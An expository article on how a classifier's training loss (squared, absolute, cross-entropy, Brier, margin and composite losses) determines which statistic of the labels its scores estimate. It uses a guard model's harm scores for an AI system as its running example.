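# Which statistic a training loss makes a classifier's scores estimate

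## How a loss picks out one summary of the labels

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Most classifiers compute a number for each input, called the score, and compare it with a threshold. To train a classifier, developers collect examples with known labels and choose a loss, a formula that assigns a penalty to each combination of score and label. They then adjust how the classifier computes scores to make the average penalty over the examples as small as they can.

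One input can often have several labels, and a single score then has to summarise them. The loss determines which summary the score estimates. If every input had one correct label, the choice of loss would hardly affect what the score means, because any sensible loss is smallest when the score matches the label. Statisticians worked out much of the correspondence between losses and summaries while studying forecasts, and it also applies to classifiers.

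### Why one input has several labels

A guard model is a classifier that screens requests to an AI system, or the system's responses, for harmful content. Suppose ten reviewers rate the severity of one request, with 0 for harmless and higher numbers for worse. Their ratings are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. A rating of 3 or more counts as "harmful", so three of the ten reviewers rated the request harmful. If the developer picks one reviewer at random to supply the training label, the label is "harmful" with probability 0.3.

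Labels also vary because the classifier has less information than the labeller. A locksmith and a burglar can type the same question about a lock, and a reviewer who has the rest of the conversation may label the two differently. For a model that reads only the question, they are one input with two labels. A guard model also lacks information when it checks a response that another model is still writing. The part generated so far, the prefix, may continue harmlessly or not, so it doesn't determine the label of the finished response, even if all reviewers would agree on that label after reading the full response.

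In each case the model is trained on a distribution of labels. The label probability η(x) is the chance that the process that produced the training labels gives input x the label "harmful". For the request above, η = 0.3. That number depends on these reviewers and the cut-off at 3 as well as on the request.

### From the total loss to the loss at one input

L(s, y) is the loss of score s when the label is y. The expected loss of s at an input is the average of L(s, y) over the labels that input could receive, weighted by their probabilities. The minimiser is the score with the smallest expected loss. A statistic (or functional) is any rule that turns a distribution into a number, as the mean does. For a given loss, the minimiser depends only on the label distribution, so every loss with a unique minimiser defines a statistic.

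Training doesn't handle inputs one at a time, though. It minimises a single average over all of them. To see why this makes no difference for a sufficiently free model, let f(x) be the model's score for input x and P(x) the share of inputs that are x. The total expected loss is

Σₓ P(x) · (expected loss of f(x) at x).

The score f(x) appears in only one term of this sum. If each score can vary independently, changing f(x) changes only that term, so the total is smallest when every term is smallest. The weight P(x) scales its term but doesn't change which score minimises it, so a request that makes up a millionth of the traffic has the same best score as it would if it made up half. *Predictive Independence Testing, Predictive Conditional Independence Testing, and Predictive Graphical Modelling* (Burkart and Király, 2018) proves a general version that also covers continuous inputs. The proof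 is that at each x, no other score has a smaller expected loss than the minimiser, and averaging over x preserves this inequality.

### Three losses on the same ten ratings

Now treat the ten ratings as the full distribution of severity for the request, and suppose the model must output one severity number.

The squared-error loss is (y − s)². The derivative of the expected loss with respect to s is 2(s − mean), which is zero when s equals the mean, here 20/10 = 2. Expanding the square gives an expected loss of 6.4 + (s − 2)², where 6.4 is the variance of the ratings.

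Under absolute error, |y − s|, a small increase in s adds to the loss for each rating below s and subtracts the same amount for each rating above it. When s is between 0 and 1, four ratings are below it and six are above, so raising s reduces the total loss. When s is between 1 and 2, six are below and four are above, so raising s increases the total loss. The minimum is therefore at 1, the median. It doesn't depend on how far above it the large ratings are. If the last reviewer had written 80 instead of 8, the median would still be 1, while the mean would rise to 9.2.

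The last loss is 1 if the score s differs from the rating by any amount and 0 if they match exactly. Its expected value is the share of reviewers whose rating differs from s. Four reviewers wrote 0, more than gave any other rating, so the score that minimizes the expected loss is 0, the mode.

| Score | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected penalty for any miss |
|---|---|---|---|
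| 0 | 10.4 | 2.0 | **0.6** |
| 1 | 7.4 | **1.8** | 0.8 |
| 2 | **6.4** | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

So three perfectly trained models would give this request severities of 2, 1 and 0, and each would be correct by its developer's standard.

The losses give different answers because the ratings are skewed. Suppose the reviewers had written 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4. Three of ten would still call the request harmful, but the ratings would be symmetric around a single peak at 2, and all three losses would give 2. Halkiewicz (2025), in *Compatibility and Exclusivity of Loss Functions under Statistical Optimality*, studies more generally which changes to a loss change the best decision. Squared and absolute error have the same minimiser on symmetric distributions but different minimisers on skewed ones. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant or adding a term that depends only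 on the label does not change the best decision.

Halkiewicz proves that when you mix two losses with different unique minimisers, the target moves through a continuum of values as the weight shifts from one loss to the other. On the ten ratings, training on the plain sum of squared and absolute error gives a score of 1.9, which is neither the mean nor the median. It is hard to say in words what this score summarises, and I suspect the same is true of many hand-tuned mixtures.

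### The same losses on a yes-or-no label

Most guard models train only on the category, not on the severity. If we code "harmful" as 1 and "harmless" as 0, the request has label 1 with probability 0.3.

If a label is 1 ("harmful") with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, its mean is 0.3, so squared error gives a score of 0.3. The expected absolute error is 0.3(1 − s) + 0.7s = 0.3 + 0.4s, which is smallest at s = 0. Penalising every miss equally also gives 0, because a model that answers "harmful" at random with probability s is wrong with probability 0.3(1 − s) + 0.7s, which equals the expected absolute error. Burkart and Király treat scores as probabilities of random answers in this way to show that randomising never beats naming the most probable class.

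Minimising absolute error would also give a score of 0 at η = 0.01 or η = 0.49. A developer therefore can't use a model that minimises absolute error to send a human every request with at least a 20 per cent chance of harm, because the model's ideal scores are the same for every η below one half. Squared error keeps that information because it is a strictly proper loss, which means that only the true label probability minimises it in expectation.

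A distribution over yes-or-no labels has only one free number, so the mean determines all of it, but the mean of a distribution over severities leaves out most of the information. If all ten reviewers had rated a second request 2, squared error would give it the same score as the first, even though none of them thought it harmful. Burkart and Király construct pairs like this, with one distribution spread out and the other concentrated on the first one's mean, to show that the best predictor under squared error can completely miss a real difference between inputs.

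### Consistent losses and elicitable statistics

So far we have started with a loss and worked out which statistic it picks out. A developer usually works in the other direction, starting with the summary she wants and looking for a loss that produces it. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009), a review published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2011, contains the standard vocabulary for this problem.

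A loss is consistent for a statistic if, for every label distribution, no score has a smaller expected loss than the statistic. Absolute error is consistent for the median. (This is unrelated to the consistency of estimators.) The loss is strictly consistent if, in addition, no other score ties with the statistic. The statistic is not always a single number. At η = 0.5, for example, every score from 0 to 1 is a median and has an expected absolute error of 0.5. Gneiting therefore allows a statistic to be a set.

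A statistic is elicitable if some loss is strictly consistent for it. The mean is elicitable because squared error is strictly consistent for it, but the variance is not elicitable, so no loss will make a single score converge to the variance of the reviewers' ratings. Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues (2014) explain in *Elicitation and Identification of Properties* that the elicitable statistics are exactly those that an algorithm can estimate for each input by minimising average loss on data. They add that the same restriction applies when a developer trains a model in some other way but chooses its settings, or tests the result, by comparing average losses.

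In 1971, Leonard Savage identified the family of losses that are consistent for the mean, which includes squared error and many others. In 1985, Kent Osband asked the more general question of which losses are consistent for a given statistic, in work that Gneiting describes as fundamental and unpublished. The term "elicitable" came later, from Lambert, Pennock and Shoham's *Eliciting properties of probability distributions* (2008), a paper for a conference on electronic commerce. The word fits that setting because someone who pays a forecaster according to a loss wants honest reporting to be the most profitable policy.

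Two further terms describe how a model's scores compare with the actual labels, rather than the loss used to train it. A model is calibrated when a fraction p of the inputs it scores p have the label. For example, about 300 of 1,000 requests with a score of 0.3 should be harmful. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups scores into bins and averages the gap between score and observed frequency, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose 450 of those 1,000 requests are harmful, as are 10 per cent of another 3,000 requests with a score of 0.1. The first bin holds a quarter of the requests and has a gap of 0.15, and the second has no gap, so the ECE is ¼ × 0.15, or about 0.04.

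Calibration is a weaker condition than having every score equal η(x). Suppose half of all requests have η = 0.1 and half have η = 0.5. A model that scores every request 0.3 is calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its scores don't distinguish the two groups.

### Comparing models with a mismatched loss

The same correspondence applies when people use losses to compare finished models rather than train them. Gneiting argues that the usual practice, in which forecasters issue some number and an evaluator then averages some error measure, can rank the forecasters absurdly. He simulates a volatile asset whose daily value is the square of a normally distributed quantity. The variance σ² of that quantity changes from day to day, and the asset's long-run average value is 1. Four forecasters compete over 100,000 days. The statistician knows the process and predicts each day's true mean, σ². The optimist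 always predicts 5, and the pessimist always predicts 0.05. "Mr. Bayes" also knows the process, but learns the error measure in advance and issues whichever number minimises it.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error as a share of the outcome | Error as a share of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
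| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Among the first three, the pessimist wins on two of the four measures and the optimist on one, though neither knows anything about the day being forecast. The statistician loses on those three because she reports a mean, and the evaluators haven't told her that they reward something else. Under absolute error, the best forecast is the median, which for this skewed distribution is only 0.455σ². When the error is divided by the outcome, days with tiny outcomes dominate the average, so the best forecast is as close to zero as possible, and Mr. Bayes submits 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing by the forecast instead favours high forecasts, and the best is 2.366σ².

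The same reversal occurs for the request with η = 0.3. A classifier that reports exactly 0.3 has an expected absolute error of 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42, while one that outputs 0 for everything has an expected absolute error of 0.30. On requests like this one, ranking guard models by absolute error on yes-or-no labels therefore favors the model that never flags anything.

Gneiting says evaluators can either announce the loss beforehand, so that forecasters can aim at its minimiser, or name the statistic they want and score it only with losses consistent for it. In his view, they can use several error measures at once if all of them are consistent for the same statistic. As a counterexample, he cites the US Census Bureau, which planned to judge its population estimates by both root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. The two have different minimisers, so no procedure could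 be best on both.

### What has to hold for a trained classifier

The pointwise argument applies to the expected loss and a model that can output any score for each input. Real training uses a finite sample and a particular model, so the claim that the score converges to the statistic needs three assumptions.

The training set must be large enough for its average loss to approximate the expected loss. Even ten independent verdicts on one request give only a rough estimate of its label probability η, with a standard error of about 0.14 when η = 0.3. Training sets often have only one verdict per request, in which case the classifier has to pool evidence across similar requests.

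The model must also be flexible enough to give each request its own best score, and training must find those scores. If the model cannot set the scores of different requests independently, the weights P(x) that dropped out of the argument matter again, and common requests pull the scores of rare ones towards their own.

Finally, the training labels must come from the distribution the developer cares about, because minimising the loss recovers a statistic of the labels used in training. If crowd workers label the requests but the developer wants to know what her policy team would decide, the model will estimate the crowd workers' judgement, even with perfect training and unlimited data.

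## Losses that make the score a probability

For the request with η = 0.3, squared error gave a score of 0.3 and absolute error gave 0. A developer who wants to read a score of 0.3 as a 30 per cent chance of the label "harmful" therefore needs a strictly proper loss. Two common ones are the Brier loss, which is squared error applied to a 0-or-1 label, and cross-entropy, or log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the label that occurred. For a request with a score of 0.3, cross-entropy is −log 0.3, about 1.20, if the request is harmful, and −log 0.7, about 0.36, if it is harmless.

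Both losses began as ways to grade forecasters. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to find a penalty that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic version two years later.

Below, q stands for a score between 0 and 1. (Many classifiers compute an unbounded number first and then convert it to such a q.)

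### Proofs for three losses

The expected loss of q is η·L(q, 1) + (1 − η)·L(q, 0). For the Brier loss this is

η(1 − q)² + (1 − η)q² = η(1 − η) + (q − η)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only at q = η. At η = 0.3 the first term is 0.21, so even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.21.

For cross-entropy the expected loss is −η log q − (1 − η) log(1 − q). Its slope in q is

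−η/q + (1 − η)/(1 − q) = (q − η) / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so the expected loss falls until q reaches η and rises after it. The only minimum is at η, and its value for the running example is 0.61.

The expected absolute error is η + (1 − 2η)q in general, which gives the earlier 0.3 + 0.4q at η = 0.3. This is a straight line in q. It slopes upward when η is below one half, so its minimum is at q = 0, and downward when η is above one half, so its minimum is at q = 1.

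Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, show that the loss |y − q|ʳ is proper only when r = 2. For r above 1, the minimiser satisfies (1 − q)/q = ((1 − η)/η)^(1/(r−1)), which gives q = η for every η only when r = 2. At η = 0.3, the score is 0.16 for r = 1.5 and 0.40 for r = 3. Cubing the errors to penalise large ones more heavily would therefore move the scores towards one half.

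A loss that counts wrong decisions is a borderline case. It is 1 when q falls on the wrong side of one half and 0 otherwise. At η = 0.3, the true probability gives the smallest possible expected loss, 0.3, but so do scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.49. Statisticians call such a loss proper but not strictly proper. Absolute error isn't proper, because at η = 0.3 a score of 0 gives a lower expected loss than the true probability.

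*Proper Scoring Rules*, a set of lecture slides from SLDS LMU, reverses the argument and solves for the loss. The loss is ℓ(q) when the label is 1 and ℓ(1 − q) when it is 0, where ℓ is an unknown function. For the expected loss to have zero slope at q = η, u·ℓ′(u) must have the same value at u = η and at u = 1 − η. Setting u·ℓ′(u) to the constant −1 meets this condition and gives ℓ(u) = −log u. Setting it to −2u(1 − u) also meets the condition and gives ℓ(u) = (1 − u)². Any other negative function that is symmetric around one half works too, so there are infinitely many strictly proper losses, even among those that treat the two labels the same way.

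### Every proper loss comes from a convex function

Savage called his 1971 account of the whole family "figurative". Gneiting and Raftery (2004) supplied the rigorous version in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2007.

Fix a report q and let the true probability η vary. The expected loss of q is then a straight line in η, since η enters only as a weight. Put a minus sign in front, so that higher is better, and draw one such line for every possible report. Let G(η) be the height of the highest line at η. A curve that follows the highest of many straight lines is convex, meaning that it bends upwards like a bowl. The loss is proper exactly when the line for report q reaches the curve at η = q, which makes it the tangent to the curve at that point. The heights of this tangent at η = 1 and η = 0 are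 minus the two losses:

L(q, 1) = −G(q) − (1 − q)G′(q)

L(q, 0) = −G(q) + qG′(q).

Conversely, any convex curve on the interval from 0 to 1 gives a proper loss. The loss's two values at q are the heights that the curve's tangent at q reaches at the two ends of the interval. If the curve has no straight stretches, the loss is strictly proper.

The Brier loss comes from G(q) = −q(1 − q). At q = 0.3 this curve has height −0.21 and slope −0.4, so the formulas give L(0.3, 1) = 0.21 + 0.28 = 0.49 and L(0.3, 0) = 0.21 − 0.12 = 0.09, which are the squared errors 0.7² and 0.3². Cross-entropy comes from G(q) = q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q), which is minus the entropy of the label.

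The same picture shows what a wrong report costs. The excess of the expected loss of q over the smallest possible expected loss is the gap at η between the curve and its tangent at q:

G(η) − G(q) − (η − q)G′(q).

Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence. For the Brier loss it works out to (q − η)². For cross-entropy it is

η log(η/q) + (1 − η) log((1 − η)/(1 − q)),

the Kullback-Leibler divergence, information theory's usual measure of how far one distribution is from another.

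Both gaps are zero only when q = η, but they grow differently. Suppose one guard model scores the running request 0.02 and another scores it 0.60. The Brier excess is 0.078 for the first and 0.090 for the second, so the first model is slightly better. The cross-entropy excess is 0.58 for the first and 0.18 for the second, which makes the second model better. Waghmare and Ziegel write that proper losses can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinitely many observations, and they see no way to avoid choosing a loss to suit the application.

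### Proper losses as averages over decisions

A second general form makes that choice easier to think about. A guard model's score is usually used to decide whether to block a request. Suppose the penalty is c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a missed harmful request. Only the ratio matters, so the two penalties can add up to 1. The average penalty is c(1 − η) for blocking a request and (1 − c)η for letting it through, so blocking has the lower penalty when η is greater than c. A developer who thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm has c = 0.2 and should block every request whose label probability is above 0.2.

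The cost of the decision that results from comparing q with c is itself a loss on q. It is proper but not strictly proper, because, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, it can't distinguish between scores on the same side of the threshold. To make every difference between scores count, average this loss over all thresholds, with some weight ω(c) on each. A harmless request with score q causes a false alarm at every threshold below q. A harmful one causes a miss at every threshold above q. The averages are therefore

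L(q, 0) = ∫ c·ω(c) dc, over thresholds from 0 to q

L(q, 1) = ∫ (1 − c)·ω(c) dc, over thresholds from q to 1.

With the constant weight ω(c) = 2, the integrals are q² and (1 − q)², which together give the Brier loss. With ω(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), they are −log(1 − q) and −log q, which give cross-entropy.

Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that essentially every proper loss on a yes-or-no label has this form, and Buja and colleagues read the theorem as a statement about mixtures of decision errors. The loss is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight. If thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4 had no weight, then at η = 0.3 all scores in that range would have the same expected loss. The weight ω equals G″, the curvature of Savage's curve, and the slope of the expected loss is (q − η)·ω(q). The cross-entropy slope worked out above is a special case.

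The excess loss is a weighted total, over all thresholds, of the extra expected loss from wrong decisions. If the true probability is 0.3 and the model reports 0.2, its decisions are wrong only at thresholds between 0.2 and 0.3. At a threshold c in that range, the wrong decision has an expected loss 0.3 − c higher than the right one. Integrating this difference over the range with a constant weight of 2 gives 0.01, which is (0.3 − 0.2)².

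The Brier loss weights all thresholds equally. Cross-entropy gives a threshold of 0.1 about 2.8 times the weight of a threshold of 0.5, and a threshold of 0.01 about 25 times. Cross-entropy's weight grows without limit as the threshold c approaches 0 or 1, and its penalty for a wrong score grows without limit as the score becomes more confident. If a request scored exactly 0 turns out to be harmful, the Brier loss is 1 and the cross-entropy is infinite.

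### When the model cannot fit every request

If a model can give every request its own score, all strictly proper losses lead to η, so the choice among them matters only when the model has to compromise. Suppose two requests are equally frequent, one with η = 0.5 and one with η = 0.01, and the model can only output s for the first and s/10 for the second. The first score is right when s = 0.5, but the second is right when s = 0.1.

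At the best compromise, the slopes of the two expected losses cancel:

(s − 0.5)·ω(s) + (1/10)·(s/10 − 0.01)·ω(s/10) = 0.

The factor of 1/10 appears because the second score moves only a tenth as fast as s. For the Brier loss, ω is constant and drops out, which leaves 1.01s = 0.501, so s is about 0.496. For cross-entropy, substituting the weights and clearing fractions gives 0.2s² − 1.16s + 0.51 = 0, so s is about 0.479. Cross-entropy pulls s further towards the value that fits the second request because its weight at a score of 0.05 is about five times its weight at 0.5.

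The difference is small, and under both losses the second score is still almost five times too high. But harmless requests are normally far more common than doubtful ones, so the next table repeats the calculation with more copies of the second request.

| Copies of the second request for each copy of the first | Brier loss: the two scores | Cross-entropy: the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.496 and 0.050 | 0.479 and 0.048 |
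| 10 | 0.464 and 0.046 | 0.337 and 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.300 and 0.030 | 0.141 and 0.014 |

In the last row the choice of loss changes decisions, because each loss makes the model more accurate at the thresholds that loss weights most. A developer should block the first request and let the second through, whether the threshold for blocking is 0.2 or 0.02. At 0.2, the model trained on the Brier loss does this, while the model trained on cross-entropy lets both through. At 0.02, the cross-entropy model makes the right decisions, while the Brier model blocks both.

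Buja and colleagues conclude that a developer who knows roughly which threshold she will use should pick a loss whose weight is concentrated near it. They call this tailoring and illustrate it with an artificial example by Hand and Vinciotti, in which the label probability rises like a spiral ramp over a square. The boundary between points above and below any given probability is a straight line, but the lines for different probabilities aren't parallel, so a linear model can match any one of them but not all at once. When Buja and colleagues fitted such a model to 4,000 simulated points with cross-entropy, its boundary for a probability of 0.3 ran almost parallel to the true boundary for 0.5. With a loss tailored to 0.3, the model's boundary came close to the true boundary for 0.3.

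They found a more modest benefit on real data, the medical records of 724 people, some with diabetes. They split the records at random 400 times, trained a linear model with cross-entropy on half of the splits and with a loss tailored to high probabilities on the other half, and compared the costs of the resulting decisions. Tailoring clearly reduced the cost at a threshold of 0.95, had a borderline effect at 0.9, and did slightly worse than cross-entropy at 0.5. They expect smaller gains for flexible models, which have less need to compromise, so tailoring may not help a large neural network much.

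There is also a good argument for staying with cross-entropy. Minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation, the standard method for fitting statistical models, which makes the best use of a large sample if the model can represent the true probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel add that different proper losses favour different solutions on finite samples, even when they share an ideal solution.

When a model is restricted, the estimate from a sum of several proper losses can also depend on how the losses are weighted. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (Hu and Kash, 2025) considers targets such as the variance, which no single loss elicits but which can be computed from the mean and the mean square. The ten severity ratings have a mean of 2, a mean square of 10.4 and a variance of 6.4. Suppose the model must describe them with a Poisson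 distribution, whose variance always equals its mean. The fitted variance is 2 if all the weight is on the squared error in the mean, 2.76 if all of it is on the squared error in the mean square, and 2.75 if the weights are equal. All three are far below 6.4, and the closest comes from ignoring the error in the mean. In most of Hu and Kash's simulations, too, the estimate moved steadily in one direction as a weight increased, and setting one weight to zero often worked best.

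### Soft labels

So far each training label has been 0 or 1. Developers sometimes use a soft label instead, a probability t such as the share of reviewers who called the request harmful. Cross-entropy then becomes

−t log q − (1 − t) log(1 − q).

For a fixed q, this loss is linear in t, so the average loss over many labels equals the loss at the average label. The proof above, with the average of t in place of η, shows that the loss is lowest when q equals that average. Ten copies of the running request, three labelled 1 and seven labelled 0, have the same average loss at every q as one copy labelled 0.3. If three raters gave the request soft labels of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the best score would again be 0.3.

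The average Brier loss is also smallest when q is the average label, although (t − q)² isn't linear in t. It equals the loss at the average label plus the variance of t, which doesn't depend on q. The minimiser of absolute error, however, can depend on more than the average label. If every copy of the request has the soft label 0.3, the average of |t − q| is smallest at q = 0.3, but if the labels are 0 or 1 with the same average, it is smallest at q = 0.

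Soft labels that change the average label also change what the score estimates. Label smoothing, a common training technique, replaces 1 with a number such as 0.95 and 0 with 0.05. For the request in the running example, the average label is then 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32, so the score estimates 0.32 instead of 0.3.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested the equivalence of hard and soft labels on 10,000 small photographs for which many people had each named the object shown. They trained one set of networks on the full distribution of answers (soft labels) and another on a single answer per photograph, drawn afresh from that distribution on each pass through the data. The expected loss is the same for both, and random drawing only adds variance to the training steps, mostly where people disagree. Cross-entropy against the human answers was 0.510 with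 soft labels and 0.505 with drawn ones, a difference well within the variation between runs. Training on the majority answer alone, which does not average to the full distribution, gave 0.728.

This works only if the answers are drawn repeatedly. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each drawn answer for 50 passes before drawing again, the loss rose to 0.669. Over those 50 passes, a photograph's average label was the one answer drawn. In a training set with only one verdict per request, the average label is that verdict throughout training.

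*Hard labels* can also reduce accuracy in a much simpler model. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) includes a proof for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of an input's features through a fixed curve to get a probability. Suppose the true label probabilities have exactly this form and each training example has its true probability as a soft label. Then, as long as there are more examples than weights and no feature is redundant, the training loss has its minimum exactly at the true weights, because every prediction equals its label at those weights. With one 0-or-1 label per example, the minimum depends on which labels were drawn, and it converges to the true weights only as the number of examples grows.

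## Surrogate losses whose scores must be converted

When a classifier computes an unbounded score v before any conversion to a probability, the simplest rule is to block the request if v is positive. The loss can then use v directly. If we code "harmful" as y = 1 and "harmless" as y = −1, the product yv, called the margin, is positive when the decision is right and negative when it is wrong. A margin loss is a function φ of the margin alone.

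The count of wrong decisions also comes from a margin loss, which is 1 for negative margins and 0 for positive ones. This loss is flat on either side of zero, so a small change to the model usually leaves the count unchanged and doesn't show which changes would reduce it. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, note that minimising the count is computationally intractable for many kinds of model. Developers therefore use a surrogate loss, which is easier to optimise. The score that minimises the surrogate is usually not a probability, but a formula can often convert it into one.

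### The best score under four margin losses

The expected loss of a score v is ηφ(v) + (1 − η)φ(−v). Its slope is zero when

φ′(−v)/φ′(v) = η/(1 − η).

The right-hand side is the odds that the request is harmful, here 3/7. For the logistic loss, the left-hand side simplifies to e^v, so the best score is the logarithm of the odds. For the exponential loss, it is e^(2v), so the best score is half the logarithm of the odds. For the squared loss, it is (1 + v)/(1 − v), which gives v = 2η − 1. The squared hinge loss equals the squared loss for margins up to 1 and is zero for larger margins. Since 2η − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the two losses have the same best score whenever the label is uncertain.

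| Loss | φ(m) | Best score | At η = 0.3 | Converting back to η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−m)) | log(η/(1 − η)) | −0.847 | 1/(1 + e^(−v)) |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | ½ log(η/(1 − η)) | −0.424 | 1/(1 + e^(−2v)) |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | 2η − 1 | −0.4 | (1 + v)/2 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − m)² | 2η − 1 | −0.4 | (1 + v)/2 |

The squared loss also penalises correct scores that are too confident. For a harmful request, it is 4 at a score of 3, the same as at a score of −1, while the squared hinge loss is 0 at a score of 3.

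The conversion in the first row, the sigmoid, is so common that software may apply it to any unbounded score. For the running request's exponential-loss score, it returns 0.396 instead of 0.3. The relative error is larger for requests that are probably harmless. For example, a label probability of 0.01 comes out as 0.09. A developer who blocks everything above 0.2 on this scale therefore blocks every request with η above 0.06.

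With the squared loss, the best scores run from −1 to 1. The sigmoid maps them to values between 0.27 and 0.73, so a threshold of 0.2 would block every request.

### Links and composite losses

The link is the invertible function that converts the score into a probability. (*Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) uses the word this way, but *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) uses it for the inverse function, from probabilities to scores.) A composite loss converts the score with a link, then applies a loss on probabilities to the result. If the loss on probabilities is strictly proper, its expected value is smallest when the converted score equals η, so the best v is the score that the link converts to η. Halkiewicz credits the theory of these losses to a 2010 paper by Reid and Williamson.

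All four losses in the table are composites of this kind. The logistic loss is cross-entropy with a sigmoid link. Substituting v = 2q − 1 into the squared loss (1 − v)² gives 4(1 − q)², four times the Brier loss. The exponential loss becomes √((1 − q)/q) for a harmful request and √(q/(1 − q)) for a harmless one. Written as an average over decision thresholds, it weights a threshold c by 1/(2(c(1 − c))^(3/2)). A threshold of 0.01 therefore has about 127 times the weight of a threshold of 0.5, compared with about 25 times under cross-entropy.

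One can also build a margin loss from a concave curve of smallest expected losses and a link. In a proof, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) applies Savage's construction to the curve to obtain a proper loss, then adds the link to get a loss on unbounded scores.

With a sufficiently free model, the choice of link doesn't affect the final probability, but it does affect how training gets there. The slope of the expected loss in v is

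(q − η) · ω(q) · (slope of the link at v),

where ω is the threshold weight from the previous section. The slope of the sigmoid is q(1 − q), which exactly cancels the weight of cross-entropy and leaves q − η. With the Brier loss and a sigmoid, the slope is 2(q − η)q(1 − q). Suppose a harmful request has a score of 0.001. Cross-entropy pushes the score up with a slope of about 1, while the Brier loss does so with a slope of about 0.002, so training hardly corrects the mistake. The link (1 + v)/2 removes this problem for the Brier loss, since the slope is again q − η, but then a score outside the range from −1 to 1 converts to a "probability" below 0 or above 1.

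A link's range can also be too narrow. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* uses a clipped sigmoid, a + (1 − 2a)/(1 + e^(−v)), for losses that are finite only for probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. With a = 0.05, the link can still return 0.3 for the running request. But it can't return 0.01 for a request with η = 0.01, because it never returns less than 0.05, and the expected loss for that request keeps falling as v goes to minus infinity. The paper's theory excludes cases like this, where the best probability is at the end of the link's range.

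Recent work on composite losses mostly varies the proper loss rather than the link. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) cites studies that trained language models with proper losses other than cross-entropy, learned a multiclass proper loss, or shaped a proper loss's curvature to reduce error in a later estimate.

Halkiewicz proves that two smooth, strictly decreasing margin losses have the same best scores exactly when they have the same link, provided the requests' label probabilities cover the whole range from 0 to 1. For example, the best score for the loss log(1 + e^(−λm)) is the log-odds divided by λ. At λ = 2 this is also the best score for the exponential loss, which has a quite different formula. Changing λ from 2 to 1 changes the best score, even though only a constant in the formula changes. So the raw scores of two guard models aren't comparable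 unless their losses have the same link. The models' ideal scores do agree after each is converted with its own model's link.

### Why the decision can be right when the probability is wrong

A surrogate loss is classification-calibrated if its minimiser always predicts the more likely class. For a margin loss, this means that v is positive when η is above one half and negative when η is below one half. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex margin loss has this property exactly when φ is differentiable at 0 with a negative slope there.

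The proof of sufficiency starts from the slope of the expected loss at v = 0, which is (2η − 1)φ′(0). For the running request this is −0.4φ′(0), which is positive because φ′(0) is negative. Moving the score a little below zero therefore reduces the expected loss. Because the expected loss is convex, it keeps rising to the right of zero, so any minimum must be at a negative score. The same argument with the signs reversed covers requests with η above one half.

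Bartlett and colleagues show why a kink at zero matters using the loss φ(m) = e^(−2m) for negative margins and e^(−m) for positive ones. This loss is decreasing and strictly convex, but its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. As a result, the best score is exactly 0 for every η between 1/3 and 2/3. Requests with η = 0.4 and η = 0.6 get the same score, so however the developer classifies a score of 0, one of the two decisions is wrong. The running request, with η = 0.3, is just outside this range and gets −0.05.

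The gap between a model's average surrogate loss and the minimum also limits how many extra wrong decisions the model can make. If its average squared loss is within 0.01 of the minimum, its error rate is within 0.1 of the lowest possible. For the exponential loss, the same gap guarantees an error rate within 0.14 of the lowest possible.

None of this determines how far from zero the score must be. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), satisfies the theorem's conditions, but its best score is −1 for every η strictly between 0 and one half, so, as with absolute error, no link can recover η from it. With the losses in the table, a developer who wants to block every request with η above 0.2 can convert that threshold instead of the scores. The threshold on v is then −1.386 for the logistic loss, −0.693 for the exponential loss and −0.6 for the two squared losses.

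### Changes to cross-entropy

Scores from a classifier trained with cross-entropy may still need converting after the sigmoid if the developer altered the labels, the weights or the loss itself. In the table below, q is the score after the sigmoid.

| Change | Best q | At η = 0.3 | Recovering η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing of α | (1 − α)η + α/2 | 0.32 for α = 0.1 | (q − α/2)/(1 − α) |
| Weight w on harmful examples | wη/(wη + 1 − η) | 0.5 for w = 7/3 | q/(q + w(1 − q)) |
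| Focal loss with exponent γ | No simple formula | 0.42 for γ = 2 | g(1 − q)/(g(q) + g(1 − q)), with g given below |

A developer can undo each change exactly if training has reached the minimiser and she knows α, w or γ. She can't infer these settings from the scores alone, because a score of 0.42 could come from a request with η = 0.3 under focal loss or from one with η = 0.42 under ordinary cross-entropy.

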